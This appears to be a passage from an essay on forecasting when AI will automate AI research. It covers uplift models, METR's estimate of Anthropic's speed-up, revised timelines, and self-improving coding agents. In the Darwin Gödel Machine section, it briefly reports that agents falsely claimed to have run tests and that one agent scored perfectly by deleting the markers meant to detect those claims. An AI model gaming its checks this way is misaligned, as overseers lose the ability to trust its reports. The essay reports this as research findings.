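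By August the group preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. If uplift is u today, the milestone needs U, and the doubling time is d months, the wait is:

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. Each of the other rows in the table replaces one of these estimates with another figure the group discusses.

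| Change | Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| Higher threshold | 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| Faster doubling | 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| Lower uplift today | 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| Higher uplift today | 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |

The largest differences come from disagreement about how much AI was already helping in August 2026. The 1.2 is the top of the range METR measured in a study of developers, and the 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. None of the rows allows time for a discovery that faster coding can't produce.

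### A faster search with the same number of steps

Counting the unknown steps explicitly changes the estimate. In the earlier example, a goal needed one, four or seven more steps with equal probability, and researchers found 0.5 steps a year. The average wait was 8 years, with a 90% range of 0.3 to 19.7 years. If AI doubles the rate to one step a year, the average wait falls to 4 years and the range becomes 0.2 to 9.9 years.

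That changes the timeline a lot, but the chance that seven steps remain is still one in three. Uncertainty about the number of steps accounts for 60% of the variance at either rate. A forecaster who learns that research has sped up should therefore expect the goal sooner, but has learned nothing about how many discoveries it needs. The calculation assumes that AI speeds up the search for every step equally, which may be wrong.

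### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The most detailed public estimate of the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main findings.

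METR publicly relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

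METR also guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Research can speed up without AI doing any of it, as apparently happened in 2024 when reasoning models arrived.

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that it said could help its competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. As Mowshowitz points out, METR reported no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Even so, METR's access makes its judgement worth much more than an outsider's guess.

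### The forecasters' revision

On November 10, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One can get this number from METR's figures. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds 0.72 to the original rate of 1, for a total of about 1.7. With the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

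The forecasters had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Others who follow the subject closely were also surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI progress, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Benjamin Todd had written earlier in 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI's help to researchers was probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

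The new forecast is mostly about when AI will become a superhuman researcher, which the group defines roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. After METR's report, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

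They reached these dates with several rough methods:

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI keeps getting better at choosing research directions, at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated keep rising | Late 2027 |
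| Uplift per index point | Each further point on the capability index brings a growing amount of extra uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | AI can keep accelerating its own software progress without more hardware | Sometime in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | Faster AI speeds up further research | Median of February 2027 |

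The methods' agreement is less significant than it looks because they share a small pool of evidence, much of it from Anthropic, and several use METR's estimate directly. Most also assume that a quantity that has been rising recently will keep rising. If a superhuman researcher needs an ability that current training doesn't produce, all the methods could be wrong for the same reason.

The February 2027 result depends especially heavily on the new speed-up estimate of 1.7. The forecasters kept the model's original assumptions and discarded every run that didn't match this estimate. In a typical remaining run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

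A surprising measurement is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Suppose the chance of a large speed-up was 4% beforehand, and METR would report a figure like this 60% of the time if the speed-up was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that it is real is then 0.04 × 0.6/(0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1), or 20%. The 60% and 10% are invented, and the 4% came from a model that may have been poor. But discarding every model run that disagrees with METR's estimate treats that estimate as exact.

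Lifland and colleagues tried different parameters and structural changes to find what had gone wrong in their model, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought such errors very unlikely to undermine the main result. They therefore made a fairly large revision before working out why they had been wrong.

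Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, again assuming no slowdown. He keeps the range wide because a small change in an exponential's growth rate can greatly shift the date when it reaches a given level.

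### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) derives this step by step.

Models improve through more training compute and better methods. METR was confident that training compute hadn't grown faster than before, so any extra progress has to come from better methods. If the two normally contribute equally, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress. The total rises from two units to four, and compute still supplies only one, so methods must supply three instead of one. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

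Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each. With the same compute, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra then adjusts for easy ideas running out faster and suggests a labour uplift of around 10. Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12.

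That agreement is striking, but the 12 comes from informal polls in which employees chose an emoji on Slack. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), controlled trials showed that AI from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down, while newer models sped them up. The trials probably understate the benefit, because some developers now decline to take part or leave out the tasks where they expect AI to help most.

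Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the large uplifts because they imply trades that he suspects Anthropic's researchers would reject. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply an uplift of only about 1.3, enough to raise overall progress by 10–12%. This question is better than asking people how many times faster they feel, because it makes them consider what they would lose. But it uses GPT-5.2 as the baseline, so it leaves out whatever that model already contributed. The answers also come from OpenAI, and 1.3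 is probably too low for Anthropic, as Tadepalli himself expects. Still, the result makes an uplift of 12 much harder to believe.

### Limits on experiments

Tadepalli's other main objection is that Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but according to Tadepalli it didn't rule this out. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to:

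(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

For methods to improve three times as fast with compute on its usual trend, labour has to be 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4, times as productive. If R&D compute is twice its trend, the extra compute multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37, so labour has to be only about 4.2 times as productive.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would sensibly buy them more compute, and that counting this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. But he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, while METR's staff saw internal data. Resolving the disagreement would require a figure that Anthropic has not made public. If he is right, future acceleration depends more on how quickly companies can get chips, which is harder to speed up than writing code.

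He adds that Google DeepMind caught up publicly with OpenAI and Anthropic in the months before November, although people thought its internal models were weaker. That would be strange if progress depended mainly on having the best in-house AI for doing research. But it is only weak evidence against a large speed-up, since DeepMind has a lot of computing power and its internal models may be better than outsiders assumed.

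Better research taste could produce more progress from a limited number of experiments. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, a system that chooses experiments well enough to raise the rate to one in 10 gets twice as many improvements from the same chips. This is why the AI Futures Project pays so much attention to taste. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

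Figures from OpenAI also show very uneven abilities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that take people two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. People still have to do the work that agents fail at, and that work takes up a growing share of the time as everything else gets faster.

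In the model of unknown steps, the average wait is 8 years if there are four steps that take an average of two years each. If AI makes the search for every step ten times as fast, the average wait falls to 0.8 years. If AI speeds up only three of the steps tenfold, it falls to 2.6 years, because the fourth still takes an average of two years.

Testing could easily limit the pace of research, because AI may help researchers produce ideas faster than they can test them. An AI laboratory can run many of its tests on a computer, so this bottleneck should be less severe than in biology, but the laboratory still has to wait for large training runs.

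None of this shows how soon AI would surpass people outside AI research. Tadepalli notes that METR's report concerns only progress towards automating AI research. People who expect a longer wait usually argue that other limits, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, would slow AI down even after AI research is automated. The 35–65% forecast for all white-collar work therefore needs an argument beyond those in the METR report.

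### Whether AI can find unplanned stepping stones

If AI scores higher on well-specified tasks, it may have become very good at following measures of progress. But an ambitious objective requires a step those measures don't point to. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a fairly direct test of whether an AI search can reach such steps.

It is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The language model inside stays the same, but the agent can change the tools and procedures around it. The process works as follows:

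1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and those that have produced few descendants so far.
2. Let it study its failures on a set of programming problems and modify its own code.
3. Test the new agent.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score went down.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. In a comparison without the archive of old agents, each round modified only the latest agent, and the score reached only about 23%. In another comparison, the original agent made all the modifications, and the score reached about 39%. Keeping old agents therefore mattered more than having improved agents make the modifications. The best agent's ancestors also included two agents that scored worse than their parents, which a program that kept only improvements would have discarded.

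This is probably the best evidence that Stanley and Lehman's advice to keep stepping stones applies to AI research done by AI. But the search still had a target, because people chose the programming problems and the score influenced which agents had descendants. The changes it found, such as better file-editing tools and generating several solutions before choosing one, were useful but fairly ordinary.

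The search could also select agents that scored well without solving the problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

Later in 2025, Wenyi Wang and colleagues found with the Huxley-Gödel Machine that an agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would perform. Choosing agents by their descendants' performance instead gave better results with less computing. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang and colleagues let the program also rewrite its procedure for proposing improvements. The program added features such as a lasting memory, some of which helped in new subjects. Both systems make the search better at recognising a useful ancestor, but somebody still has to supply a way to measure success.

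Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) used a similar approach on programs and mathematical constructions, and kept a varied collection of candidates. It found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. It also sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the training run by 1%. A program could check every one of these discoveries against a fixed measure.

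Claude went further than these systems when it proposed the chain of theta lifts for the Riemann hypothesis, because it had no score to show how close an unfinished proof was. AI can therefore find at least some unplanned steps when it has a definite goal and can check its reasoning. There is much less evidence that AI notices valuable results that serve no current goal, as a person did with the melted chocolate bar. When AI models replaced Picbreeder's users, they kept breeding pictures of foxes and fishbones. Forecasts that use a single rate for both kinds of discovery may be too optimistic about the second.

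### How to word a forecast

"Superhuman AI researcher in 2027" leaves out most of what somebody would need to use the forecast or check it later. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts for an Automated Coder were more informative, because each forecaster gave a distribution:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
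| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, but the 90% dates are 40 years apart. The largest disagreement is therefore over how long the wait could be if progress is slow. Uncertainty about how many steps are missing should show up in this late part of the distribution.

These forecasts were also conditional on development going as fast as was technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen has to account for possible slowdowns. If the chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance falls below 50%, to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, without any change in views about the technology.

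The event also needs a test, but the AI Futures Project's definition depends on a choice that may never arise, because no company is likely to fire all its researchers to show that it could. A laboratory could partly substitute for that test by asking OpenAI's question about giving up headcount every few months, always comparing the best AI with no AI, and publishing the answers. AI would be a long way from a superhuman researcher if the answer were 40%, and much closer if it were 95%.

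A good forecast also lists what would change it, before the evidence arrives. For a superhuman AI researcher, the list might include:

- **Later dates:** Anthropic's scores return to their old rate of growth, or its figures show that R&D compute grew far above trend.
- **Earlier dates:** other developers show the same acceleration, or an AI chooses and develops a training method that matters as much as reasoning training did.
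- **A wider range:** coding and mathematics keep improving quickly, but models still can't design a useful evaluation.
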